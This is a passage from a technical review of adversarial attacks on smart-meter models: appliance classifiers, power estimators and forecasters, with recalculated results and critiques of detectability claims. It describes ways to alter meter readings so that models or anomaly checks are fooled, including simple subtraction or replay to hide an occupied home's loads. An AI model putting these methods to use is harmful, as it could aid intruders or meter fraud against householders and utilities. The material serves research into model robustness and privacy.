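An image attack with a maximum-change budget has no such imbalance, because a dark pixel may change by as much as a bright one. Repeating the experiment with a limit in watts would show how much of the difference comes from the furnace data and how much from the ratio, but Wang and Srikantha did not do this. The answer matters because an intruder who wants an occupied house to look empty has to hide loads, while a householder on holiday who wants the house to look occupied has to add false ones.

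### Fewer than one edit in four

Wang and Srikantha report a success rate, the share of edits that stayed within the limits and fooled the substitute, and a transfer rate, the share that fooled the target. They also set a confidence margin, which made the attack continue until the substitute gave the wrong label with some probability to spare. At $r = 0.3$ the results were as follows, where the last column is calculated from the other two:

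| Confidence margin | Success rate | Transfer rate | Fooled both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.46% | 61.43% | 23.6% |
| 20% | 35.71% | 64.61% | 23.1% |
| 30% | 30.77% | 71.43% | 22.0% |
| 40% | 28.02% | 72.55% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 21.42% | 74.36% | 15.9% |

The last column assumes that the transfer rate counts only edits that had already fooled the substitute. The paper doesn't state this, but its percentages support it. They can't come from the 2,000 test traces the paper describes, because any share of 2,000 is a multiple of 0.05% and 38.46% is not. The smallest number of tests that gives all five success rates is 182. With 182 tests, 70 edits fooled the substitute at the 10% margin, and 43 of those 70 rounds to 61.43%. The other four rows fit in the same way. So at the 10% margin the attack fooled the target in 23.6% of the tests, not 61.43%, with an uncertainty of about plus or minus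 six percentage points because there were so few tests.

Raising the margin leaves fewer edits, but each is more likely to fool the target. At 10%, 27 of the 70 edits that fooled the substitute fail against the target, compared with 10 of 39 at 50%. An attacker who wants as many wrong labels as possible should therefore choose the lowest margin in the table. A high margin suits an attacker for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences.

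Anyone trying to reproduce these numbers would have to guess the margin rule. As printed, it requires the substitute's highest probability on the edited trace to exceed its highest probability on the original by the margin. If the only labels are "on" and "off", the highest probability is never below 50%, so a 50% margin would be almost impossible to meet, yet 21.42% of the edits met it. Either the experiment used a different rule or the substitute divided its probability among more labels.

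The review by Zhang and colleagues reports that this attack misclassified more than 40% of active appliances, but it does not give the ratio limit used. Because hiding an appliance that was on was easier than making one that was off appear on, the rate for active appliances alone should be higher than a rate that covers both states.

Wang and Srikantha also compared their attack with a white-box method that used the target's parameters, and theirs did about as well or better in most cases. But they let the white-box method change only 30% of the readings (18 of 60), so the comparison doesn't show that knowing the parameters is of little use. They also tested the fast gradient sign method, with no limit on the size of its edits. It fooled the substitute most often, but few of its edits transferred to the target. They had enlarged each edit only until the substitute's label changed, so the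 edited readings may have been too close to the substitute's decision boundary to fool a slightly different model.

### Five British appliances

Singh and Sikdar trained another research group's classifier design on UK-DALE and attacked it. The design uses a separate model for each appliance, and they tested the models for a kettle, a vacuum cleaner, a microwave, a hair dryer and a toaster. They trained the target models on 80% of the available training data and the substitute models on the remaining 20%.

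Each step of Singh and Sikdar's attack moves the trace a fixed Euclidean distance in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the wrong label. The version without queries stops when the substitute's label changes. The version with queries checks the target's label before each step, at most four times per trace, and stops when that label changes. They ran both versions twice, counting an output as wrong in one run if it differed from the true label, and in the other if it differed from the target's label for the unedited trace.

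| Wrong outputs | Against true labels, no queries | Against true labels, up to four queries | Against target's own labels, no queries | Against target's own labels, up to four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 35.9% | 71.3% | 47.5% | 76.7% |
| Vacuum cleaner | 30.0% | 56.4% | 21.8% | 57.9% |
| Microwave | 37.2% | 60.9% | 35.5% | 54.7% |
| Hair dryer | 45.9% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 82.1% |
| Toaster | 42.6% | 68.6% | 37.3% | 69.7% |

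Measured against the true labels, all five target classifiers stayed below the 50% error rate of a coin toss when the attacker made no queries, but exceeded it when the attacker could make four.

Success rates measured against true labels include mistakes that the target was already making. If the target mislabels an unedited kettle trace, the attack with queries stops at its first check, and the unchanged trace counts as a success. Success rates measured against the target's own labels count only outputs that the edit changed. Wang and Srikantha also counted this way, so their 23.6% is best compared with the 21.8% to 52.5% that Singh and Sikdar's attack achieved without queries.

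The attack needs no queries if it uses true labels, but the attacker must then know whether the kettle was on. Someone who can see only the whole-home readings would have to guess, perhaps with the substitute model. Pushing a trace away from the label the target classifier gives it takes one query per trace, because the attacker must first learn that label.

An attacker who queries the target can tell when to stop and can also make larger edits. Without queries, the attack stops as soon as the substitute is fooled, even if one more step would have fooled the target. Some of the jump from 35.9% to 71.3% for the kettle may therefore come from larger edits, and an attacker who always took an extra step or two might get part of the gain without queries. Wang and Srikantha's confidence margin is based on the same idea.

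Singh and Sikdar do not report the size of their edits, the step length or any total limit in watts, and nothing in their algorithm keeps readings above zero. Their success rates could be higher than Wang and Srikantha's because the substitute model was better, the appliances were easier to attack or the edits were larger. Neither paper reports how often random changes of the same size would have flipped the label.

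In 2021, the pair published a white-box attack on load-monitoring classifiers trained on UK-DALE and on REFIT, a dataset of 20 British homes. They describe it as the first white-box attack on such models, and the 2022 paper takes its test of concealment from that earlier work.

### Whose homes trained the substitute

Singh and Sikdar say that their attacker has no access to the target's training data. The substitute model learned from different recordings, but they came from the same dataset of five houses. Singh and Sikdar do not mention dividing the data by house, so both models may well have trained on the same kettle. A real attacker would have to train the substitute on data from other people's homes.

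In *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, Ombiro (2026) found that an ordinary classifier's average F1 score on REFIT was 0.548 when training and test data came from the same pool of houses and 0.447 when the test houses were new. Samples from one house share its appliances, its background load and its residents' routines. Ombiro tested no attacks, and a drop in accuracy does not translate directly into a drop in attack transfer. Still, a substitute model trained on the target's own houses has probably learned many of the same patterns as the target, and one trained on other houses would share fewer of them.

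The shared data also help explain why four queries were enough. Singh and Sikdar note that an efficient query-based attack on image classifiers needed more than a thousand queries per example on average. Wang and Srikantha's experiment is the stricter test, because their attacker has no labelled recordings and needs 1,210 queries or more to build the substitute. Singh and Sikdar say that Wang and Srikantha's attack starts from some of the target's training data, but Wang and Srikantha themselves say it starts from the five made-up hours.

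Neither paper covers enough appliances to support a general rate. In Ombiro's experiment, the choice of appliance explained 38% of the variation in F1, compared with 8% for the choice of model. Attacking a furnace that runs for long stretches may also be quite different from attacking a microwave, which is on for less than 1% of the day in REFIT.

### Would a detector notice?

Both papers claim that existing checks would miss their edits, but neither ran a detector on them.

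Wang and Srikantha argue that changes within a small ratio limit would stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors. They name two, a one-class support vector machine and an "autoencoder forest", as examples in real use in Europe and Asia. To support the argument, they plot one day of readings with a single hour edited at $r = 0.2$, and the edited hour does not stand out. The argument is plausible for checks that look for large spikes or drops, but weaker for a detector that has learned how neighbouring readings relate. The limit applies to each reading separately, so it would let a steady hour at 1 kW alternate between 1.2 and 0.8 kW. An edit that only lowers readings could also remove up to 0.2 kilowatt-hours from that hour, and a comparison with the meter's running total might reveal the gap.

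Singh and Sikdar treated each input as a vector and drew histograms of the vectors' lengths and of their angles to a chosen direction. The histograms for edited and unedited inputs looked alike, and they concluded that outlier detection could not defend against the attack. This does not follow, because a histogram describes the whole set while a detector examines one trace at a time. Take a trace whose vector has a length of 10,000, which is within the range of their kettle data, and suppose the attacker raises one zero reading to 500 watts. The new length is

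$$\sqrt{10{,}000^2 + 500^2} \approx 10{,}012$$

The trace's length as a vector has grown by about 0.1%, and its angle has changed by no more than three degrees. Neither change would show up in the histogram, but the trace now contains a 500-watt spike where there was no load. Shuffling the readings within every trace would leave all the lengths unchanged, even though the traces would no longer make sense.

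Singh and Sikdar's edits may be hard to detect, but their test would have given much the same result for many easily detected edits.

### What an attacker with write access could do anyway

Both papers assume that the attacker can already rewrite meter readings, for example through a compromised meter, router or utility database. An attacker with that access can hide a furnace without a substitute model, gradients or queries. One way is to subtract 0.6 kW from every reading while the furnace runs, which leaves roughly the trace the house would have produced with the furnace off. Another is to replace an hour of readings with real readings from another day. A detector that judges only the shape of a trace would have little basis for flagging either edit.

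The gradient methods change the readings less. In the furnace example, subtraction changes them by 55%, well above a ratio of 0.2 or 0.3. The smaller change helps an attacker only if the utility's checks catch a 55% change and miss a 20% one. Comparing the readings with the running total might be such a check if its tolerance is between the two. Neither paper compares its attack with subtraction or copying, so the experiments don't show whether an intruder or a thief would gain anything from the extra work.

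Wang and Srikantha's estimate of the harm is also too high. In their example, an attacker makes a home energy manager classify a running 600-watt furnace as off, so the manager cannot move its use to cheaper hours. They estimate that the furnace adds $99.72 to the monthly bill. At the Ontario prices they list, that is the cost of running a 1,000-watt load non-stop for 30 days, and a 600-watt furnace would cost about $60. The household would lose even less than that, because the attack only costs it what better scheduling would have saved.

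### Compared with images, and since 2022

Wang and Srikantha allowed changes of up to 30% to each of 60 readings, but fooled even their own substitute model in fewer than 40% of tests. Goodfellow's group fooled an image network with far smaller changes, so the results fit the prediction that short inputs are harder to attack. But they are weak evidence for it, because the models and tasks differ and neither study varied the length of its input.

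Few researchers seem to have followed up on either attack. The 2023 review by Zhang and colleagues discusses only Wang and Srikantha's paper under load monitoring. Related work from 2025 and 2026 mostly addresses other problems. Ombiro studies accuracy in new homes, and *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* covers protecting householders from models that analyze their meter readings. No one appears to have published a replication of either attack on homes outside the original datasets, or a newer attack on appliance on/off classifiers with its budget given in watts.

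## Edited meter readings against models that estimate appliance power

A power estimator outputs a number of watts rather than a label, so no natural threshold separates a successful attack from a failed one. For example, an edit that lowers the estimate for a boiling kettle from 2,040 watts to 1,700 gains the attacker something, but it doesn't clearly count as a success. Researchers therefore measure the error in the estimates, in watts, over a window or a longer stretch of data.

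The usual measure, mean absolute error, can be much smaller when an attack hides an appliance's use than when it makes an idle appliance appear to be running. A model that misses every boil of a kettle may have an average error of only 26 watts, while one that estimates a constant 400 watts for an idle kettle has an average error of about 400 watts. An attack that maximises the error will therefore tend to make the model report power that the appliance isn't using.

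A householder who wants privacy cares whether the estimates still reveal when the appliance runs. The correlation between estimated and true power is a better measure of this. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated, and adding the same 400 watts to every estimate doesn't change it.

### One step against two networks

Bousbiat and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method on two convolutional networks with similar structures. The sequence-to-point network estimates power only at each window's midpoint, while the sequence-to-sequence network does so at every reading. They trained both on four months of data from one UK-DALE house, with a reading every 30 seconds, and tested them on one month. A budget of ε = 0.10 had these effects:

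| | Sequence-to-point: error (W) | Sequence-to-point: F1 | Sequence-to-sequence: error (W) | Sequence-to-sequence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 12.4 → 126.6 | 0.67 → 0.39 | 12.9 → 51.6 | 0.66 → 0.66 |
| Kettle | 5.4 → 9.5 | 0.86 → 0.77 | 6.3 → 7.2 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Microwave | 6.0 → 11.7 | 0.63 → 0.34 | 7.4 → 10.0 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Fridge | 15.0 → 39.3 | 0.83 → 0.61 | 17.6 → 29.6 | 0.79 → 0.62 |

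The sequence-to-sequence network's error for the washing machine rose fourfold, but its F1 did not change. This is probably because the threshold is 500 watts, so an idle machine estimated to use 40 watts still counts as "off". A third measure, which squares each error and so gives large errors the most weight, barely changed (0.76 to 0.75). The fridge's threshold is only 10 watts, and its F1 fell in both networks.

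Bousbiat and colleagues summarise the damage to the sequence-to-point network as an average F1 decline of 20% "even with small amounts of noise". This figure matches the result at ε = 0.10, where average F1 fell by 0.22. At the smallest ε, 0.01, it fell by only 0.04, and most of that drop came from the fridge. At the largest, 0.25, the washing machine's F1 fell to 0.13.

They conclude that the sequence-to-sequence design is more robust. The gap may have two other causes, both in the software. They used the open-source toolkit Deep-NILMTK, whose code (*Source code for deep_nilmtk.model.baselines*) averages the sequence-to-sequence network's estimates over all the windows that contain a reading. An edit that works in some windows and fails in others therefore loses much of its effect. With two of its three ways of scaling the output, the code also replaces any negative output of this network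 with zero. The gradient is then zero, so it gives a gradient attack no direction, even if a larger edit could raise the output. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore be a weakness of the attack. The experiment did not include an attack with several steps or perturbations transferred from the other network, either of which would have helped to settle this.

The experiment also computes a separate perturbation for each window, so the same reading may go up by the full budget in one window and down in the next. Someone who alters the meter's output can send only one value per reading, so these results probably describe an attacker who can rewrite each window just before it enters the model.

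### How many watts is 0.10?

The toolkit narrows down what these unitless budgets could mean in watts. Bousbiat, Faustine and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Neural NILM*, explain that it normalises the whole-home power before the model receives it. Deep-NILMTK's *Preprocessing package* gives default values for doing so: a mean of 329 watts, a standard deviation of 450, and a range from 0 to 1,500. It sets no default type of normalisation, and the code also provides for a logarithmic scale. With the default values, the three budgets would allow these changes to a reading:

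| ε | Scaled by standard deviation | Scaled by range | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 W | 15 W | about 1% |
| 0.10 | 45 W | 150 W | about 10% |
| 0.25 | 113 W | 375 W | 22% down to 28% up |

The ε values are unlikely to be in raw watts, because changing each reading by a tenth of a watt could hardly produce errors of 100 watts. A reasonable guess is that the experiment scaled readings by their standard deviation, as Zhang and colleagues did when they introduced the sequence-to-point network. An ε of 0.10 would then equal half the power of a 90-watt fridge. If the experiment scaled by the range instead, the same ε would exceed the fridge's full power, so it would not be a small change for that appliance.

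He and colleagues give no unit for their budget, δ, either. They attacked the sequence-to-sequence network of Zhang and colleagues, who scaled the data with a different standard deviation for each appliance: 400 watts for a fridge, 700 for a washing machine, 800 for a microwave and 1,000 for a dishwasher. If He and colleagues used the same scaling, an attack with δ = 0.1 could change each reading by up to 40 watts for the fridge model and 100 watts for the dishwasher model.

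### Finding the worst change for a whole window

The method of He and colleagues, ADV-NILM, starts from the error itself. Let $X$ be a window of whole-home readings, $f(X)$ the model's estimates for one appliance, $Y$ the appliance's true power and $E$ the perturbation. The attacker wants

$$\max_{\|E\|_\infty \le \delta} \; \| f(X+E) - Y \|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute errors over the window. Two approximations simplify this. For small changes, the model behaves almost linearly:

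$$f(X+E) \approx f(X) + J E$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the number of watts by which estimate $i$ rises when reading $k$ rises by one watt. The second approximation is that the unattacked model is right, so $f(X) \approx Y$. Substituting both leaves

$$\max_{\|E\|_\infty \le \delta} \; \| J E \|_1 = \max_{\|E\|_\infty \le \delta} \; \sum_i \Big| \sum_k J_{ik} E_k \Big|$$

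The true power no longer appears, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. The attacker does need it for the one-step method if the loss is the squared error. Unlike a classifier's loss, the squared error has a gradient proportional to the model's existing error, so a perfect estimate gives the attacker no direction.

He and colleagues apply their zero-sum billing rule to each window, and its cost to the attacker depends on the Jacobian. Take a window of two readings and two estimates, with a limit of one watt per reading. The largest effect always occurs with every reading at its limit, and reversing all the signs gives the same total, so only two changes need checking:

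| Rows of the Jacobian | Effect of (1, 1) | Effect of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) and (1, −1) | 1 + 0 = 1 W | 3 + 2 = 5 W |
| (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 W | 1 + 0 = 1 W |

In the first case, the best change is (1, −1), which already sums to zero, so the billing rule does not reduce the effect. In the second, the best change is (1, 1), and the rule cuts the effect from 5 watts to 1. The first model responds mainly to differences between neighbouring readings, while the second responds mainly to their overall level. The networks that Zhang and colleagues inspected had learned both kinds of response, so the rule should weaken the attack on a real network without stopping it.

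Different estimates in the same window can also require different changes to the readings. If the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), an attacker who targets either estimate alone can move it by 2 watts, but no single change moves the two by more than 2 watts in total. A sequence-to-point network avoids this conflict because it has only one output per window. This may be another reason it did worse in Bousbiat and colleagues' experiment.

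### Five steps from a random start

With 200 readings there are $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, combinations of signs, far too many to check. He and colleagues instead start each entry of the perturbation at a random value between −1 and 1, improve the perturbation with five steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, and then multiply the result by δ. Each step moves an entry by roughly 0.1, so an entry that starts at −0.8 and should end at +1 gets no further than about −0.3. If the best direction stayed the same throughout, about a quarter of the entries would still have the wrong sign at the end.

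An entry that starts at 0.9 can reach 1.4, and the published algorithm never scales it back, so the edits may exceed the stated budget by up to about half. The billing version can also exceed the limit. It subtracts the average change from every entry so that the changes sum to zero, which turns (1, 1, −1) into (0.67, 0.67, −1.33) and leaves the third entry a third over the limit of 1.

Adding steps did not always increase the error. For the UK-DALE dishwasher, the error rose from 42 watts after one step to 58 after five and 67 after six, but was only 50 after fifteen. These figures need some caution because the correlation reported for fifteen steps is −1.23, which is impossible.

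### A microwave that never switches off

He and colleagues trained on two REDD houses and tested on a third, and did the same with one UK-DALE house for training and another for testing. The windows held 400 readings for REDD and 200 for UK-DALE. With full knowledge of the network and δ = 0.1, the attack without the billing rule gave these results:

| | REDD: error (W) | REDD: correlation | UK-DALE: error (W) | UK-DALE: correlation |
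|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 19.84 → 27.99 | 0.89 → −0.01 | 22.49 → 58.28 | 0.92 → −0.13 |
| Fridge | 37.36 → 52.93 | 0.74 → 0.04 | 25.13 → 32.79 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Washing machine | 12.37 → 30.31 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 9.60 → 427.31 | 0.67 → 0.27 |
| Microwave | 27.01 → 588.44 | 0.38 → 0.10 | 8.54 → 31.04 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Average | 24.15 → 174.91 | 0.74 → 0.27 | 16.44 → 137.35 | 0.64 → 0.12 |

One appliance accounts for much of the increase in each dataset's average. The REDD average rises only from 23 to 37 watts without the microwave, and the UK-DALE average rises from 19 to 41 watts without the washing machine.

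Almost all of the microwave's error is power that the microwave never used. He and colleagues also report that the model overestimated its total energy by a factor of about 25, which implies that the real microwave averaged some 23 watts and the attacked model estimated about 610. The root mean square error, 598 watts, is close to the mean absolute error, so the model must have been wrong by a similar amount at nearly every reading. An eavesdropper would be unlikely to believe that a microwave runs day and night. The whole-home total would also reveal the mistake whenever the house drew less than 610 watts, because no appliance can use more power than the entire house.

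The REDD dishwasher is a much better result for privacy, although its error rose by only 8 watts. Its correlation fell from 0.89 to about zero, so the estimates no longer reveal when the dishwasher runs. The REDD washing machine's error more than doubled, but its correlation rose slightly, so an eavesdropper could still pick out every wash.

The budget δ also affects error and correlation differently. For the UK-DALE washing machine, a δ of 0.02 raised the error from 10 to 25 watts and cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.37. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the error from 61 to 427 watts, far more than a linear model would allow, but only cut the correlation from 0.29 to 0.27. A householder would get most of the concealment from the smallest edit, and larger edits would mainly add power to the estimate that the appliance never used.

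The method computes a separate perturbation for each appliance, but the meter sends a single stream of readings, so a householder who wants to conceal both the fridge and the dishwasher needs one perturbation that works against both models. One could look for it by stacking the two Jacobians, but the paper tests each appliance on its own. The household would also have to hold back its readings until a window was complete, because the perturbation depends on every reading in it. He and colleagues say the calculation takes milliseconds, but for UK-DALE the window takes 20 minutes to fill.

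### The billing rule in practice

Averaged over the four appliances, the zero-sum rule did not appear to weaken the attack. On UK-DALE, the error was 135.59 watts with the rule and 137.35 without it. On REDD, the attack was more effective with the rule, with an error of 249.99 watts compared with 174.91 without it.

On REDD, the accurate-billing rule cut the microwave's error from 588 watts to 36 but raised the washing machine's from 30 to 882. This points to a poor search. A constraint only removes options, so the unrestricted search had evidently missed a far more damaging change to the washing machine's windows. Which appliance's estimate is worst seems to depend partly on the random start, or on how badly the linear approximation fits. He and colleagues conclude that accurate billing does not reduce the attack's effectiveness, but a search this erratic cannot measure how much the rule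 weakens the attack.

The rule does protect the bill. Even if the electricity price changed in the middle of a window, an edit that added 100 watts for the first ten minutes and subtracted the same energy afterwards would move only about 17 watt-hours into the wrong price period.

### Image-style attacks and random noise

He and colleagues also ran several gradient attacks on the same network with δ = 0.1. Two came from image classification and two from earlier work on models with a single numerical output:

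| Error (W) | REDD microwave | UK-DALE washing machine |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27.01 | 9.60 |
| Fast gradient sign | 24.95 | 28.15 |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.68 | 93.12 |
| Single-output attack, gradient descent | 21.34 | 56.67 |
| Single-output attack, gradient ascent | 84.00 | 93.16 |
| ADV-NILM | 588.44 | 427.31 |

The fast gradient sign method made the microwave estimates more accurate, perhaps because its single large step overshot, and the squared-error gradient may have contributed. ADV-NILM looks about five to seven times as strong as the next best attack, but this comparison uses the two cases out of eight in which it added hundreds of watts to the estimates. For the UK-DALE fridge, where it added less than 8 watts, the paper gives no figures for the other attacks. If ADV-NILM also exceeded its budget, the comparison favoured it even more.

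He and colleagues say they adapted these methods because no earlier attack targeted load disaggregation. But Bousbiat and colleagues had published their one-step attack on the same type of network the year before.

He and colleagues compared ADV-NILM with random noise on all four UK-DALE appliances. Adding random noise is a common way to provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about an individual from published data. The noise came from an existing scheme at its strongest published setting. It raised the model's error from 22.5 to 25.6 watts for the dishwasher and from 25.1 to 27.8 for the fridge, and hardly changed either correlation. ADV-NILM added between 3 and 54 times as much error as the noise did, depending on the appliance. The linear argument for well-chosen signs predicts a factor of about 14 for equal-sized changes to 200 readings,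 but the paper doesn't give the size of the noise in watts, so the changes may not have been equal. The guarantee of differential privacy holds against any model, an advantage these scores don't measure, whereas ADV-NILM computes its edits for one network and may fail against another.

### Four other networks, one fridge

To test whether the attack transfers to other models, He and colleagues computed perturbations on the sequence-to-sequence network and fed the edited readings to four newer models, including convolutional, recurrent and attention-based designs. They report results only for the fridge, and the figures for the original network match those from the run with the billing rule.

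| Fridge error (W) | REDD | UK-DALE |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence (source of the edits) | 37.4 → 56.3 | 25.1 → 32.8 |
| SGN | 31.6 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 27.1 |
| LDwA | 29.2 → 71.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| MSDC | 31.7 → 80.6 | 16.1 → 26.1 |
| InFocus | 30.5 → 71.4 | 15.6 → 27.1 |

He and colleagues computed the edits for one network. On REDD, the edits harmed each of the four other models more than they harmed that network, and every correlation fell to about zero. On UK-DALE, the edits did less damage, and the four models still had correlations between 0.27 and 0.36.

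Transfer this strong is unusual, and it may have happened because the edits don't exploit anything specific to the first network. A fridge is a small load, and changes of 40 watts or more per reading might hide its signal from any model. The transfer experiment didn't include random edits of the same size, which would have tested this. A kettle or a dishwasher would also have been a harder test, because its signal is much larger than the edits. All five models seem to have learned from the same training houses, so the result is weak evidence of how well the edits would work against an eavesdropper who trained on other homes.

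### Attacks on household forecasts

Recent attacks on numerical time-series models have focused on forecasting models, which predict the next reading from the latest ones. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked a convolutional network that forecasts household power one minute ahead. They used about two million per-minute readings from a single home and about 500,000 from each of 25 homes around Austin, Texas. The network produces both a single estimate and an interval for the next value. The attacker, who knows the model, edits the input only when that interval is among the widest 10% of recent ones.

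They report that the selective attack causes errors up to 2.17 times as large for the single home, and 2.42 times for the Austin homes, as an attack that doesn't select its moments. The abstract reads as if the comparison were with the unattacked model. The errors are on a scale set by the lowest and highest readings in the initial data. If those were zero and 8 kilowatts, the smallest budget, 0.05, would allow edits of 400 watts, and the selective attack's error of 0.280 on the single home would be about 2.2 kilowatts.

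It is unclear how much of that error the attack caused. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but a wide interval normally means that the forecast is uncertain, and they note that intervals widen in volatile periods. Their attack therefore picks minutes that are hard to predict anyway. They calculate the error only over those minutes and don't report what it would be without an attack. Tripling the budget raised the selective attack's error only from 0.280 to 0.310, while the unselective attack's error more than doubled, from 0.129 to 0.287, so much of the selective attack's error was probably there already.

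Timing may still matter to an attacker who can alter only a few readings. A fair test would compare the attack with the same edits made at randomly chosen minutes, subtracting the unattacked error from both results. Defenders can also catch a bad forecast more easily than a bad disaggregation estimate, because they can check it against the next meter reading within a minute, provided the attacker hasn't altered that reading too. In an ordinary home nobody measures the fridge separately, so a wrong estimate of its power can go unnoticed indefinitely.

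## Benchmarks on time series: how often attacks work and how visible they are

The experiments on load monitoring used a few dozen homes at most. Research on other time series has far more data, mainly because of the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series including heartbeats, hand gestures and coffee spectra. A few of its datasets contain household electricity readings, so the archive allows a rough comparison of household and other signals under the same attack.

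### Eighty-five datasets and two image attacks

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, ran two attacks developed for images on the 85 datasets then in the archive. They knew of only one earlier attack on a time-series classifier, which used a single simulated dataset. On each dataset they trained a residual network, a convolutional design from image recognition, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version close to projected gradient descent. The attacker knew the network's parameters and could change each value by up to 0.1 on the dataset's own scale.

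One step reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterated attack by 56.89%, apparently in percentage points. Individual datasets differed widely:

| Dataset | Readings per series | Accuracy lost, one step | Accuracy lost, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian electricity demand | 24 | Needed a budget of 0.3 or more | Needed a budget of 0.3 or more |
| Engine noise | 500 | 57.9% | 70.2% |
| Small kitchen appliances | 720 | 38.4% | 57% |

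The Italian series are the shortest in the archive and were the second hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this to length, because a short series gives the attacker fewer points to change, which is the linear argument. But three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated using patterns that people designed, so clear differences between classes may matter more than length. The Italian task, telling winter demand from summer demand, may have similarly clear classes. The kitchen series are longer than the engine series, yet the network lost less accuracy on them, so length cannot be the only influence.

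The kitchen dataset is the closest to a real home. It comes from a British government-sponsored study of 251 households, far more than the five in UK-DALE. Each series is one day of readings from one appliance, taken every two minutes, and the network classifies the appliance as a kettle, a microwave or a toaster. A smart plug would record this same signal, so the task involves no disaggregation.

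The archive usually rescales each series to a standard deviation of one, which allows a rough conversion to watts. A 2,500-watt kettle that runs for 15 minutes a day has a standard deviation of about 254 watts, so a budget of 0.1 is about 25 watts. That is only 1% of what the kettle draws while boiling, but the kettle is idle for 99% of the day and the attack changes the idle readings too. The algorithm doesn't stop them from going below zero, so wherever the gradient points to a lower value, the edited trace shows an idle kettle drawing minus 25 watts, which the simplest check on the data would reject. Wang and Srikantha's limit, which grows with the reading, would leave the idle readings unchanged but might also make the attack much weaker. The 57% figure therefore measures how fragile the network is, and is a poor guide to what someone could send through a smart plug.

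Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that the perturbations also transferred to a second convolutional network, reducing its accuracy by 38.2% with the one-step attack and 42.8% with the iterated one. The iterated attack was about a quarter less effective than on the first network and the one-step attack about an eighth less, perhaps because more steps fit the perturbation more closely to one network. Both networks were trained on the same series, and an attacker without the target's data would not have this advantage.

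### Why the edits show on a plotted trace

The fast gradient sign method often pushes neighbouring readings in opposite directions, as it did for the kettle trace (+30, −30, +30). Suppose a fridge draws a steady 90 watts and the budget is 10 watts:

| Watts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Alternating edit | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
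| Smooth edit | 80 | 84 | 88 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 20 |

The alternating edit turns a flat line on a plot into a visible zigzag, because the plot shows each reading at its own height. In an image, slight changes of this kind would make neighbouring grey pixels alternately a little lighter and darker, and the eye would blend them back into grey. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one reading to changing a whole row or column of pixels.

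The jagged changes an attack adds are most visible where the signal is quiet. In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the variation within windows of five readings before and after an iterated attack. In a stretch where the original series moved a lot, the attack increased the variation by a factor of less than five. In a quiet stretch, the factor was above five almost everywhere. An attack is therefore easier to hide in a whole-home trace, where several appliances switch on and off, than in the signal from a smart plug on a kettle, which is mostly quiet.

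### Smoother edits and faster ones

One remedy is to penalise jumps in the perturbation itself. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, search for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x), f(x+r)\big) + \alpha \|r\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |r_i - r_{i+1}|$$

The first term rewards a large change in the classifier's output probabilities, the second penalises the size of the perturbation, and the third adds up the perturbation's jumps. The smooth fridge edit in the table stays within the same 10-watt budget as the alternating edit but has a fifth of its jump penalty.

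Pialla and colleagues tested the smooth attack on 128 datasets against InceptionTime, a leading convolutional classifier. It succeeded about as often overall as the iterated image attack, and on most datasets its perturbations were smaller in Euclidean distance. However, the same method without the jump penalty succeeded more often on almost every dataset. On two datasets, one of beef spectra and one of car outlines, fewer edits succeeded as $\lambda$ increased. The jumps evidently help to fool the network.

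Gu and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Their SFAttack searches for the stretch of a series that best separates the classes, which for a kettle might be the boil and a few minutes on either side. It concentrates the perturbation there and perturbs the rest of the series at a tenth of the strength. It then removes the slow components of the perturbation, on the grounds that people notice a shift in level more easily than a rapid ripple. In their experiments, it removes every component slower than one cycle per eight readings.

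In tests on heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds, but not power data, SFAttack fooled three classifiers about 83% of the time, compared with about 81% for projected gradient descent. Gu and colleagues report that its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller than those of competing attacks. They state a Euclidean limit of 0.25 but list perturbation sizes between 4.6 and 15.3 for SFAttack, so it is hard to tell how small the changes were. The altered stretch was also fairly long, since they set its length to half the series.

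For a household meter, the choice between slow and fast edits depends on the time resolution of the data the target model uses. A perturbation with no slow components adds up to zero, so it automatically satisfies the billing rule of He and colleagues. With one reading a minute, its slowest wave repeats every eight minutes and almost vanishes from a half-hourly average. Such an edit could fool a model that uses the detailed trace, but would be unlikely to fool one that uses half-hourly records. A smooth shift of 10 watts survives the averaging, but adds 0.24 kilowatt-hours to billed consumption each day.

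### Fooling the detector as well

Both remedies rest on a guess about what looks suspicious. Sokerin and colleagues instead let a trained detector decide. They train it on original and attacked series, starting with strong attacks and weakening them by 20% at a time until its accuracy no longer exceeds 90%. The attack then takes gradient steps that increase

$$L\big(f(x'), y\big) - \alpha \log D(x')$$

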